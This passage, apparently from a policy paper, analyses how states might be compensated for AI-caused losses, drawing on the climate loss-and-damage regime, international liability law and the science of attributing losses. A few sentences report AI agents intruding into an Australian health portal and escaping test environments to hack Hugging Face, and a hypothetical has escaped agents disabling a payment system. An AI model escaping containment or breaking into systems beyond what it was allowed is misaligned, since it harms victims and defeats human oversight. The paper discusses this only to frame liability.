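| **High complexity** | A global financial crisis or an attack on critical infrastructure. Governments and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) step in. | Environmental degradation. Governments and companies tend to put in too little, and wait for others to act. |

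The grid helps show which losses already have someone to pay for them. Most incidents belong in the top left box, and Tran reports that large insurers are testing policies for losses from chatbot errors. Systemic shocks belong in the bottom left. The IMF mostly lends in such crises, so a state can get through the emergency but still owe the money afterwards.

AI disruption fits best in the bottom right box, although Tran doesn't mention lost jobs or exports there. The paper's examples of slow AI harm are environmental damage from computing, biased algorithms and the decay of shared knowledge. Lost exports are similar, because the harm is spread over many people, appears late and has no single party responsible. Climate change is in the same box, which is a reason to use the Fund as a model for AI disruption in particular. But it is also a reason for caution, because no other box has weaker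 institutions.

The grid is less useful for judging how bad a loss is, because neither axis measures size. Tran puts a stock market flash crash in the same box as an error in AI-assisted nuclear command. Both are complex and need an immediate response, but a state recovers from the first and may not recover from the second. A fund designer therefore also has to ask whether the state would survive the loss, because later payment cannot make up for a catastrophe.

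AI harms also cross categories, as Tran stresses. Many companies adapt the same foundation model, a large general-purpose system, for their own products. Suppose a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. On its own, this is an incident. But if the fault lies in the underlying model, the same error may appear in hospitals and insurance offices in dozens of countries, making a seemingly simple claim very complex.

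Slow harms can also lead to sudden ones. Small errors in a power grid or a tax system may build up unnoticed until the system fails. Similarly, a country that loses export income to AI disruption year after year may suddenly become unable to service its foreign debt. A scheme that covered only sudden losses would pay for the debt crisis but not for the decline that led to it.

Even incidents, the simplest category, are harder to claim for when they cross a border. Tran recalls the Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He never brought the case to a conclusion, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply. States with weak courts and small insurance markets would struggle most with such claims, so a fund might be useful to them even for incidents.

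### Evidence from economies that sell office services

AI disruption should appear first in countries that sell office services abroad, because AI can do part of the work and a foreign client can end a contract without moving a factory. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* cites the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the broader point that developing countries often rely on labour-intensive industries, and that automation may make cheap labour less valuable.

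In October 2026 Revelio Labs, a firm that sells workforce data, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall from a year earlier, and the most recent fall is the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in step with other office work. Since the launch of ChatGPT, it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

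The Philippines, one of the largest sellers of these services, reports job growth instead. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned 40 billion dollars, according to industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The part that includes call centres added roughly 60,000 workers that year and reached 1.68 million.

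Both sets of figures can be right. If rich countries have cut call-centre jobs and sent some of the remaining work to the Philippines, the number of jobs can fall worldwide while rising there. The association also includes other business services in its segment, its figures stop at 2025, and it has an interest in showing clients and investors a healthy industry.

AI might even help such exporters. Fortune (2026) cites a study in which an early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports on the site by 17.5 percent. The economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that something similar may be happening now, because companies can hire across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle.

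Growth does not rule out a loss, because the industry might have hired even more people without AI, as the economist JC Punongbayan points out in his Straits Times column. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. A government could present the difference of at least 360,000 jobs as a loss caused by AI, but Punongbayan thinks the cut is partly because the old target was too ambitious. American politicians are also trying to bring call centres back to the United States, through a bill called the Keep Call Centers in America Act and other measures, and that could reduce Philippine hiring regardless of AI. Any claim would have to solve this attribution problem by separating the effect of AI from the other causes.

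Revelio Labs found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, only 10.8 percent of call-centre workers who changed jobs moved to better-paid work such as technical support or software. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. According to a working paper by the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), which the firm cites, the jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in poorer countries, but many of them are the entry-level office jobs through which women and young people find steady work. A count of total jobs would therefore miss much of the harm from losing them.

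So far the evidence suggests that the industry is weakening worldwide, not collapsing in the countries that depend on it. A separate ILO review in June 2026, which The Straits Times also cites, found that large-scale displacement remained limited. A state that filed a claim for AI disruption today would mostly be claiming for expected growth that did not happen.

### A worked example

Even a moderate decline could exceed what existing funds pay out. Suppose outsourced services make up 8.5 percent of a state's gross domestic product (GDP) of 100 billion dollars. *Philippine Call Centers Hit $42B as Agentic AI Splits Industry*, a post on the blog of the vendor 365Outsource, gives this share for the Philippines and attributes it to the OECD. If foreign clients replace a tenth of this work with AI, the country loses 100 × 0.085 × 0.1 = 0.85 billion dollars of income a year. Assuming the government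 collects 15 percent of national income in tax, it loses about 128 million dollars of revenue.

The country also gains from using AI elsewhere. Let $s$ be the share of outsourced services in GDP, $\ell$ the fraction of them that the country loses, and $g$ the rate at which AI raises income in the rest of the economy. The country breaks even when the gain equals the loss:

$$g(1-s) = \ell s, \quad\text{so}\quad g = \frac{\ell s}{1-s} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.085}{0.915} \approx 0.93\%$$

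AI would therefore have to raise income in the rest of the economy by a little under 1 percent to make up for the loss. The required gain is higher if the loss spreads to other businesses, such as the local shops where call-centre workers spend their wages. The second row below assumes that each lost dollar of outsourcing income costs the rest of the economy another 50 cents. The third assumes that half the industry disappears, with no knock-on effect.

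| Case | Lost income per year (billion dollars) | Lost tax per year (million dollars) | Gain needed elsewhere to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the industry | 0.85 | 128 | 0.9% |
| A tenth, with knock-on losses | 1.28 | 191 | 1.4% |
| Half the industry | 4.25 | 638 | 4.6% |

These figures are rough, and the losses are smaller if the 8.5 percent counts the industry's sales rather than the income that stays in the country. But they are still large compared with any existing fund. Losing a tenth of the Philippine industry's 2025 revenue would mean a loss of 4 billion dollars a year, more than the total of all 176 requests to the climate Fund.

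The gains are harder to measure, partly because one improvement can count as both a gain and a loss. In a 2025 study cited by The Straits Times, AI assistance raised the number of problems customer support workers solved per hour by 15 percent. If clients buy 15 percent more support at the old price, the industry grows and nobody loses a job, but if they buy only as much as before, the industry needs about 13 percent fewer workers, since 1/1.15 is roughly 0.87.

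Whether the state in this example has a claim depends on whether a fund counts gross or net losses. Compensation aims to leave the harmed party as well off as before, which favours the net figure. The state would then get nothing once AI had raised income elsewhere by 0.93 percent, even though thousands of former call-centre workers would still be worse off. If the fund counted gross losses, nearly every state would have a claim, including the rich countries where call-centre employment fell first.

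The net figure seems the better basis for payments between states. If a country has gained overall, its government can tax the winners to help the losers, but it cannot do this when the gains have gone abroad. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that there are "no well-established global institutions" for large-scale redistribution between countries. Revelio Labs reports that the head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. If foreign clients kept that saving, the country exporting the support services would bear the loss without the gain, and would have the strongest claim a state could bring over AI disruption.

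### What states have asked for

Most proposals for international AI funding are about access to the technology. In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN secretary-general recommended a global fund to help developing countries obtain AI models, computing power and training. The Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024) quotes Wendy Hall, a member of the body, as saying that without such a fund "we risk going down the same route as we did with climate change". She meant that poor countries would again lack the means to deal with the problem, not that anyone should pay them for damage.

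The UN's member states then narrowed the task. As the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records, they asked the secretary-general for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, which means skills, equipment and institutions. In response, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes a Global Fund for AI that would start with 1 to 3 billion dollars and help the least prepared countries build a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models over two to four years. Governments and charities would provide the core funding, and technology platforms might donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions.

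That plan includes no payments for harm. The closest it comes is a remark, in a list of skills that countries need, that governments must invest in retraining workers whose jobs automation affects. The proposed fund would also start with the countries furthest behind, and the United Nations expects most of these to be least developed, landlocked or small island states. The Philippines is in none of these groups, although it has more to lose from automated call centres than most countries.

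The plan appeals to donors' self-interest rather than to solidarity. It describes the money as "an investment in shared prosperity", not charity, on the grounds that countries with AI infrastructure will become new markets. Donors may find this request easier to grant than the one the small islands made in 1991, but it gives them no reason to compensate a country for its losses when doing so would bring them no new customers.

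Later proposals follow the same line. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests AI development funds, run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, that would pay for research, infrastructure and public data. Danish (2026) comes closer to a grievance in *AI and the Global South*, written for the South Centre, a research body that belongs to developing countries. The paper warns that these countries could end up supplying data and cheap labour while the financial returns go elsewhere. But its main recommendations are about skills, domestic policy, flexible regulation and a stronger voice in international talks.

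AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The main themes were control, accountability and equitable access. Accountability could one day include payment, but the United States, where OpenAI is based, is wary of even much weaker commitments. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

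No government, bloc or scholar appears to have published a detailed scheme for states to compensate one another for AI disruption. Tran comes closest, surveying insurance and compensation schemes that might serve as models, but deliberately does not propose an institution. The paper also covers harm to people and communities, not a state's lost exports or taxes. By contrast, the islands' 1991 proposal already included a payment formula and conditions for claims.

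One likely reason is that the losses are still small and disputed. Another is that developing countries hope to benefit from AI, whereas island states expected no benefit from rising seas. Only 23 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to figures Danish cites, so their governments have good reason to put access first. A government that wants American companies to build data centres and train its workers also has little to gain, for now, from claiming compensation from the United States.

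## Would anyone be legally liable?

A government that wanted money for its losses from AI would need either a willing donor or a payer with a legal duty. In the climate talks, states set aside the second option. Under paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the Paris Agreement, Article 8, on loss and damage, "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The parties kept to this in the UNFCCC decision that put the Fund into operation. Rich states would probably want a similar clause before paying into an AI fund, so it matters how much a harmed state gives up by accepting one.

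### What paragraph 51 excludes

At Paris, the small islands got a separate article on loss and damage, Article 8, and the United States kept liability out of it. *Reading Between the Red Lines* (Burkett, 2016) concludes that both sides' red lines more or less held. This was possible because the clause excluding liability applies only to Article 8.

According to the legal commentary *Article 8 of the Paris Agreement*, Article 8 might have developed over time into a legal basis for claims, but paragraph 51 blocks that reading. A state can still bring a claim under general international law, which applies alongside the climate treaties. It can argue that another state broke a different part of the Paris Agreement, such as the duty to prepare a national climate plan. The parties can also agree on a compensation scheme later. *Loss, Damage and Responsibility after COP21* concludes that "all options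 remain open" for building one within the climate regime.

This was less obvious at the time. The Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* said only that it was "not clear" whether the parties had given up their rights to compensation under general law. Nine states therefore declared their own reading when they joined the agreement: the Cook Islands, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Niue, the Philippines, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. In their declarations, reproduced in the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty database, all nine say that joining does not renounce their rights under international law. Five add that nothing in the agreement takes away claims to compensation for the effects of climate change. Only Nauru mentions paragraph 51 by number, declaring that it does not stop any party from raising liability and compensation in future.

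The declarations make it harder to argue that these states waived any rights they already had, but a state can't give itself a right to compensation by declaring that it has one.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation reports that during the 2023 talks on the Fund, the United States, Germany and Australia maintained that neither the climate convention nor the Paris Agreement obliges them to pay for loss and damage. Even if they are right about the treaties, general law could still impose a duty.

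### What a claimant has to establish

The general rules on what follows when a state breaks an international obligation are known as the law of state responsibility. A state that wants another state to pay for a loss has to get through four steps:

1. Attribution of conduct: the act or omission counts as the other state's own.
2. Breach: the conduct broke a duty that the other state owed.
3. Causal link: the breach caused the loss.
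4. Reparation: the loss calls for a particular remedy, such as a sum of money.

In a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained how these rules apply to climate change. Some states had argued that the climate treaties replaced the rules. The Court disagreed, because a special rule displaces the general ones only where the two conflict or where states evidently meant it to, and it found neither here. Paragraph 51 weakened the case of the states that had insisted on it, because the Court cited it as confirmation that Article 8 does not deal with liability and therefore cannot have replaced the general rules on liability. The islands' declarations supported the same conclusion.

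Some participants objected that emissions by private companies do not count as the conduct of states. The Court replied that a claimant doesn't need to treat a company's conduct as the state's. The wrongful act is the breach of a duty to protect the climate, not the emission itself. States have their own duty to regulate companies, and a state that fails to do so is responsible for that omission. Granting licences to explore for fossil fuels, or subsidising fossil fuels, can also be a wrongful act by the state.

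A state's main duty is to prevent significant harm to the environment. This requires due diligence, which means taking all reasonably available measures. A state that takes them has not broken this duty, even if the harm still occurs. The Court called the standard "stringent" for the climate because science has established the danger beyond dispute.

A state can be responsible for a breach even if nobody has suffered a loss yet, and other states can then demand that it stop. A causal link between the breach and a loss matters only for reparation. Some states told the Court that causation was impossible to prove for climate change, and others wanted it presumed. The Court rejected both positions and kept its usual test, which requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. It also concluded that a claimant may proceed against one responsible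 state without suing the others, and that a court can assign each state its share of the damage.

Reparation is meant to undo the consequences of the breach, for example by rebuilding a destroyed road or restoring an ecosystem. Where this is impossible, the responsible state owes compensation for damage that can be valued in money. If the amount is uncertain, a court may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum within the range the evidence suggests.

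The opinion isn't binding, names no responsible state and sets no payment amounts. A claimant could get a binding judgment only against an opponent that had accepted the jurisdiction of a court or tribunal. Among the declarations that WIPO reproduces, only the Netherlands' accepts compulsory dispute settlement under the Paris Agreement. It applies only to the country's European part, and only towards parties that have done the same.

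### The General Assembly's vote in May 2026

Vanuatu and its allies asked the UN General Assembly to endorse the opinion. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly did so by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to IISD (2026), a think tank that reports on UN negotiations. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. In the resolution, the Assembly called on states to comply with their climate obligations and asked the secretary-general to report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance.

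Vanuatu's draft had also provided for an International Register of Damage to record evidence and claims. The sponsors removed it to win more votes after nearly a dozen rounds of consultations, according to Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* (2026), an Associated Press report. The US State Department had told its embassies that the proposal "could pose a major threat to US industry". A register would have preserved evidence while it was fresh and shown the total losses, though it would not have made anyone pay. Without one, each country has to document its own losses. A register might be even more useful for AI disruption, since a slow loss of contracts leaves fewer traces than a flood.

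Like the Court's opinion, the General Assembly's resolution isn't binding, so JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution confirming state obligations to combat climate change* is mistaken in reporting that the vote gave the opinion legal force. The resolution matters legally as evidence of what states believe the law to be. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) explains that states could have rejected the Court's interpretation, so endorsing it signalled that they accept it as accurate.

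The American objection matters most for AI. JURIST reports that Tammy Bruce, the deputy US ambassador, rejected as "unfounded" the Court's view that states have a legal duty to prevent global cross-border harm. A state seeking compensation for AI harm would have to rely on such a duty, quite possibly against the United States.

### Does the duty to prevent harm reach AI?

The Court's opinion is about the environment, and most losses from AI are not environmental. But the duty to prevent harm comes partly from an older and broader rule. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships, the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. In 2025 the Court cited this rule as one of the origins of the duty to prevent environmental harm. The rule would seem to cover a government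 that did nothing despite knowing that a company on its territory was running AI agents that broke into foreign networks. But the claimant would have to show that the government knew and that the intrusion violated one of the claimant's rights.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out a more detailed version in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), which covers harm to people, property and the environment. The harm must be "significant", which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. A small chance of a disaster is enough to trigger the duty. The duty can also arise after an activity has begun, for instance when an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous, or when new scientific knowledge reveals a weakness that a structure has always had. AI models would often resemble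 the weak structure, because developers may discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

But the articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. A model that wrecks the pumps of a water system might qualify, although a host state could answer that computer code has no physical quality in the sense the Commission meant. A leaked database is a weaker case, and a lost export contract is weaker still. The articles are also not a treaty, and the General Assembly only "took note" of them, according to a paper in the United Nations legal library.

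A third route is human rights law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. They admit that scientists disagree about whether AI poses such a threat, but think the size of the possible loss justifies regulation anyway.

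The Court's opinion, which came out four months later, partly supports Druzin and colleagues. The Court wrote that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". But it treated precaution as a guide to how carefully a state must carry out its environmental duty, while they treat it as a general principle that extends to any existential risk. Claims between states based on the right to life face a further difficulty, because human rights treaties protect people within a state's jurisdiction and the Court declined to spell out when this includes people abroad. Someone in Manila injured by an American company's model may not be within US jurisdiction under these treaties.

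The duty probably covers AI harms that resemble those in the older cases, in which an intrusion or physical damage began in one state and occurred in another. No court appears to have tested this.

### What due diligence would require

If the duty applies, the host state's obligation is to act with care, and it doesn't guarantee other states against every loss. The Court's criteria for climate change would translate to AI roughly as follows:

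- The state passes laws that bind AI developers, and enforces them.
- It actively looks for information about the dangers, for instance by testing models itself instead of relying on the developers' reports.
- It has the effects on other countries assessed before a company starts a risky activity.
- It notifies and consults the states that might be affected.

A government can't excuse itself by saying that its own law gave it no power over developers. Britain made a similar argument in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, after private British shipyards had built warships for the Confederacy. It claimed that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a government's obligation to amend its laws when they were "insufficient", as the International Law Commission recounts. The Commission also notes that in 1986, after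 a chemical accident at the company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, Switzerland acknowledged that it had regulated its pharmaceutical industry too loosely. In both cases a private company did the damage, and the issue was how well the government had supervised it.

The standard rises with a state's means, so it would be highest for the rich states where the most advanced developers are based. It also rises with the evidence of danger. Here AI differs from climate change, for which governments have approved decades of scientific reports. There is already good evidence that AI agents can break into computer systems, because they have done it, but the evidence that AI could cause human extinction is much more contested. A court would therefore probably expect stronger precautions against cyberattacks than against a general loss of control over AI, even though a loss of control would be far worse.

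Notification could be the easiest element to test. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia that its agent had got into the health statistics portal. If American officials knew of the intrusion during that time and did not tell Australia, Australia could cite that failure in a claim against the United States. If they did not know because no law required OpenAI to tell them, Australia could object to the lack of such a law.

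### A cyberattack by an escaped or misused model

Suppose a private developer's AI agents escape from a test and disable another country's payment system for three days, causing 200 million dollars in losses. To hold the host government liable, the victim has to show that it failed to supervise the developer. If a government agency had been running the agents, their actions would count as the state's own.

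A breach would then depend on what the government knew or should have known. The International Law Commission asks what risks a "properly informed observer" would have recognised at the time. Before 2026 a host state might have called such an escape unforeseeable. That defence is much weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face. The host would do better to show that it had responded, for example by requiring developers to isolate their tests from the internet.

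The causal link is fairly short, but the victim would still have to show that better supervision would have made a difference. If the agents exploited a flaw that no inspector could have found, the host's failure to inspect did not cause the loss. If the victim proves causation, the damage is easy to value, because the payment system's owners and users can add up what three days without it cost them.

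It is harder to hold the host responsible for deliberate misuse. In the Commission's example, its articles cover the danger that a weapons stockpile will explode by accident, because that danger comes from what the stockpile contains. They do not cover the possible use of the weapons in a war, which does not follow from the nature of the stockpile. By the same logic, the articles would cover a model that escapes but not one that criminals use for an attack. The victim of such an attack would have to rely on the *Corfu Channel* rule and show that the host knew about the attackers.

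The attackers may be outside the developer's home state. If they downloaded an American model and ran it on servers in a third country, the attack started from that country's territory. Its government also owes a duty of diligence, but the duty would be less demanding for a poor state. The Court accepted that a state without the resources to obtain and act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm. The victim could end up with a claim against a government that had little ability to stop the attack and has little money to pay compensation.

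### A faulty system sold abroad

Suppose a tax authority buys an AI system from a foreign company, and the system undercharges taxpayers for two years. The authority's natural claim is against the company, under the contract. International law adds little, because the authority chose the system and ran it on its own country's territory.

The developer's home state might still be liable if the company runs the system from there and sells access over the internet. The activity would then take place in the home state and the harm would occur abroad, as when factory smoke drifts across a border. But reasonable regulation could rarely have prevented an ordinary bug. A claim would be more plausible if regulators had known about a dangerous fault and allowed exports to continue. Even then, the Commission's articles require harm through physical consequences, and uncollected tax is a financial loss.

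Faulty systems also injure private people, whose claims against foreign companies raise the same questions as the Australian mayor's about which courts have jurisdiction and which country's law applies. The applicable law is often that of the place where the harm occurred. Several companies may have contributed to the product. Tran writes that when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, the local firm that offers it is relatively easy to hold responsible, but the responsibility of the foreign company that supplied the underlying model is unsettled. The local firm may also have much less money than the foreign company.

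The European Union has gone furthest in making such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, treats software as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can often sue an importer or another business inside it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims whose claims require proof of fault, but the EU never adopted it.

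None of this lets a government claim for its own losses. The Product Liability Directive lets only individuals claim, for harm such as injury and damaged property. The directive is also EU law, and the people most exposed to untested systems may live in countries with weaker courts.

The UN's special rapporteur on the right to development has suggested that companies could set up joint funds to compensate communities affected by climate harm, since it is hard to prove causation in court and establish who may sue (Deva, 2024, *Climate justice*). AI developers could do the same, but they would have less reason to if they expected few successful lawsuits.

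### Jobs lost to cheaper AI services

Most of the losses that worry exporting countries involve no attack or defect. Foreign clients cancel call-centre contracts because an AI service is cheaper. In the worked example, a state whose outsourcing industry shrinks by a tenth loses 850 million dollars of income a year. The state's claim would probably fail at the second step, because it is hard to name a duty that anyone has broken.

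Taking business from a competitor is not normally a legal wrong. The clients were free to change suppliers, and the AI company offered a service that worked. If it owed compensation for every contract it won, so would anyone who won business by offering something better or cheaper. Part of the Philippines' own outsourcing industry grew by doing work that people in richer countries used to do for higher wages, and the Philippine government would probably not agree that it owes those people compensation.

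The International Law Commission deliberately kept such losses out of its articles. It added the requirement of physical consequences to exclude harm from states' "monetary, socio-economic or similar" policies. Due diligence would also be hard to define. A host state could prevent the loss only by stopping its companies from selling a useful service abroad or by making them charge more for it, and the clients' own governments would have good reason to object.

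Climate change offers a possible reply, because burning coal was lawful too. The Court held that a state can be responsible for harm from lawful private activity if it failed to regulate that activity with due diligence, even when many states and companies each contributed a little. So lawful conduct can lead to liability. But the Court could point to an established duty to protect other states' environment, and there is no established duty to protect their export earnings. The exporting states would need one to make a similar claim.

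The Commission excluded economic harm only to keep its work "within a manageable scope", so the articles leave open whether such harm is lawful. A claimant still has to show that a duty exists, and cannot rely on the articles to do so.

Some of the competition may also turn out to be unlawful. A host government might subsidise its AI companies, or a company might sell below cost until its rivals close. Exporting states could then complain about the subsidy or the pricing. This argument is sound but covers only part of the loss, because AI services would probably undercut many call centres without either. Trade law is also weaker for services such as call-centre work than for manufactured goods, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies applies only to goods.

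The most promising reply is that states can agree to pay for harm from lawful activities, as they have done by treaty for dangers such as nuclear accidents. The Commission began work in 1978 on liability for acts "not prohibited by international law", and finished in 2006 with principles for allocating losses from hazardous activities. The Court's 2025 opinion did not cover such liability, because the General Assembly had asked only about breaches. A treaty on AI disruption could likewise create a duty to pay without declaring AI exports wrongful. But the host states would have to consent, and they have shown little interest in much weaker commitments.

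The objection from lawful competition therefore defeats a legal claim under present law, but not the case for a solidarity payment, which requires neither a wrong nor a duty. It does weaken the exporting states' bargaining position. When the small islands accepted paragraph 51, they could reserve their claims under general law, and ten years later the Court confirmed that those claims had survived. States that lose jobs to AI have hardly any legal claim to reserve. States at risk from cyberattacks do have claims to protect, so they would give up much more if a fund covering both kinds of loss had a no-liability clause.

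## Can a loss be traced to its cause?

A state that sues over a loss has to show that the other side's breach caused it, and a fund can require similar proof before it pays. Climate scientists have worked for more than twenty years on attribution, which means tracing a loss to a cause and estimating how much of the loss that cause explains. (The legal rule called attribution of conduct is a separate matter.) The Fund makes little use of their results. An AI fund would face a more uneven problem, because some AI losses are easier to trace than any flood and others are much harder.

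### From emissions to a damage bill

A complete attribution of a climate loss has three links:

1. **From emissions to warming.** Researchers run a climate model with and without an emitter's greenhouse gases. The difference in temperature is that emitter's contribution.
2. **From warming to an event.** They compare how often, or how severely, a flood or heatwave occurs in simulations of today's climate and of a climate without human emissions.
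3. **From the event to a loss.** They estimate how many deaths or how much damage follow from a given temperature or depth of water.

The usual measure for the link between warming and an event is the fraction of attributable risk, or FAR. Let $P_0$ be the probability of the event in a given year without warming and $P_1$ its probability with warming. Then

$$\text{FAR} = 1 - \frac{P_0}{P_1}$$

Suppose a town's river has a 1 percent chance each year of rising above three metres in a climate without warming, and a 4 percent chance in today's climate. The fraction of the risk attributable to warming is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The town can expect four such floods a century instead of one, so warming accounts for three of every four, but nobody can identify which three.

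One appealing but questionable method is to multiply the damage by this fraction. If one of the floods costs 200 million dollars, past emissions would be responsible for 150 million. The idea goes back to a 2003 essay in *Nature* on whether anyone could ever be sued for damaging the climate. According to the essay, as quoted in the Breakthrough Institute's *Turning Down the Temperature on Extreme Claims About Extreme Weather*, if emissions have made a flood ten times as likely, they account for 90 percent of its damage.

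Brown (2023) objects in *When the fraction of attributable risk does not inform the impact* that this assumes there would have been no damage without warming. In a cooler climate, the river would probably still have risen, perhaps to 2.8 metres instead of three, and flooded most of the same houses. A fairer comparison is between equally rare floods in the two climates. If a flood with a 4 percent annual chance would have cost 160 million dollars in the cooler climate, warming added 40 million, or 20 percent of the bill instead of 75 percent.

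*On the attribution of the impacts of extreme weather events* (Perkins-Kirkpatrick, Stone and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to two real events and found similar gaps.

| Event | Loss | Share by FAR | Share with rarity fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| London heat, 26 July 2006 | about 60 deaths | 37–50% | 17% (10 deaths) |
| New Zealand rain, 4 April 2017 | 7.39 million NZ dollars in public insurance payouts | 16–41% | 7% (490,000 NZ dollars) |

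Even the lower figures are uncertain, since the ten deaths in London could have been anywhere from one to 19.

Multiplying by the fraction works for losses that are all or nothing. If the town has a levee that keeps it dry up to three metres and then breaks, the smaller flood would have cost nothing, and 150 million dollars is a reasonable estimate of warming's share. Whether the method is fair therefore depends on local facts such as the height of a levee, and a fund would have to check these for each claim.

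Researchers still use the simpler method for large totals. In *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change*, Newman and Noy (2023) multiplied the losses from 185 events by published estimates of the fraction attributable to climate change, then extrapolated to the rest of the world. Their total was 143 billion dollars a year for 2000–2019, and nearly two thirds of that was the value assigned to lost lives. Lowering or raising the fractions by one standard deviation changes the total to 58 or 228 billion. If Brown is right, the estimates for floods and heatwaves are too high. Newman and Noy say they wanted to demonstrate a method, not produce a definitive figure.

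Their data also show that scientists have studied some regions less than others. The average for African floods comes from three data points, and the average for Asian storms comes from a single study. Otto (2023) notes the same gap in the Global South and the ethical question it raises for loss and damage. If a fund required an attribution study, the countries it was meant to help would find it hardest to use.

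### Heat losses and individual companies

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, connected all three links for individual fossil fuel producers. They counted emissions from the companies' own operations and from the fuel they sold, and calculated what would have happened without them:

1. They removed one company's emissions from a simple climate model and ran it more than 1,000 times with different settings. Chevron's emissions accounted for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020.
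2. They used results from 80 simulations with larger models to translate this into local heat, measured as the temperature of a region's five hottest days each year.
3. They applied a statistical relationship between heat and economic growth. In tropical regions, each extra degree on those days cuts growth by more than one percentage point, though the economy recovers after two or three years.

"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability" estimates that heat caused by emissions from 111 carbon producers cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. The losses were largest in the tropics, which contributed least to the warming.

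The results are less certain for a single disaster, which is what most claims would be about. Callahan and Mankin estimated that Chevron's emissions added $2.8 billion to Russia's losses in the 2010 heatwave, but their range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. A court could be confident that Chevron had contributed to heat losses worldwide and still not know whether it had made the Russian heatwave more costly.

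The totals also depend on when the count begins. An emitter responsible for 5 percent of emissions since 1850 caused 4.2 trillion dollars in losses, compared with 2.5 trillion for 5 percent of emissions since 1990. Climate science can't settle which start date is fair. Negotiators may also depart far from historical responsibility, as the islands' 1991 formula did by counting only a single year's emissions.

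Two of the companies responded in a Bloomberg report on the paper, which Insurance Journal (2025) republished. Chevron's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, called the paper "baseless" and said it was scientifically impossible to attribute particular weather events to a company. He overstates the difficulty, since the method produces an estimate with a range, however wide. Gazprom objected more specifically that some of its gas goes into fertiliser and plastics and is never burned, and that without its gas "energy importers would burn coal".

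The point about coal is harder to answer. Callahan and Mankin remove a company's emissions without replacing them. This measures what the company's fuel did to the climate, but not what would have happened if the company had never existed, because competitors would have sold some of the missing fuel.

The framework so far covers only extreme heat, where the evidence is strongest. According to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*, victims of the flooding and wind from Hurricane Helene in North Carolina could not readily use it. Estimates of how weather affects economic growth are also fragile. Retraction Watch reports that a different *Nature* paper, which had put the cost of climate change at 38 trillion dollars a year by 2049, was retracted after critics found problems with its data and methods.

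By May 2025, no court had made a large emitter pay damages for climate harm. Friederike Otto, a co-founder of the research group World Weather Attribution, told Bloomberg that a lack of scientific evidence was not the reason. She thought courts might not side with claimants until society had absorbed what scientists already knew.

### What scientists could say about the flood in Nepal

Three weeks after the August 2026 flood, an international team published World Weather Attribution's *Rapid Warming in the Himalaya Exacerbates Geohazard Cascades Beyond Adaptation Limits*. The team concluded that the mountain's geology determined where and how the slope failed. Warming and a shift from snow to rain may have weakened the slope by thawing the ice in its cracks and raising the water pressure inside. The team called climate change "a destabilising factor" but said it was not the fundamental cause.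 This was not a conventional attribution study, and its main finding gives no percentage.

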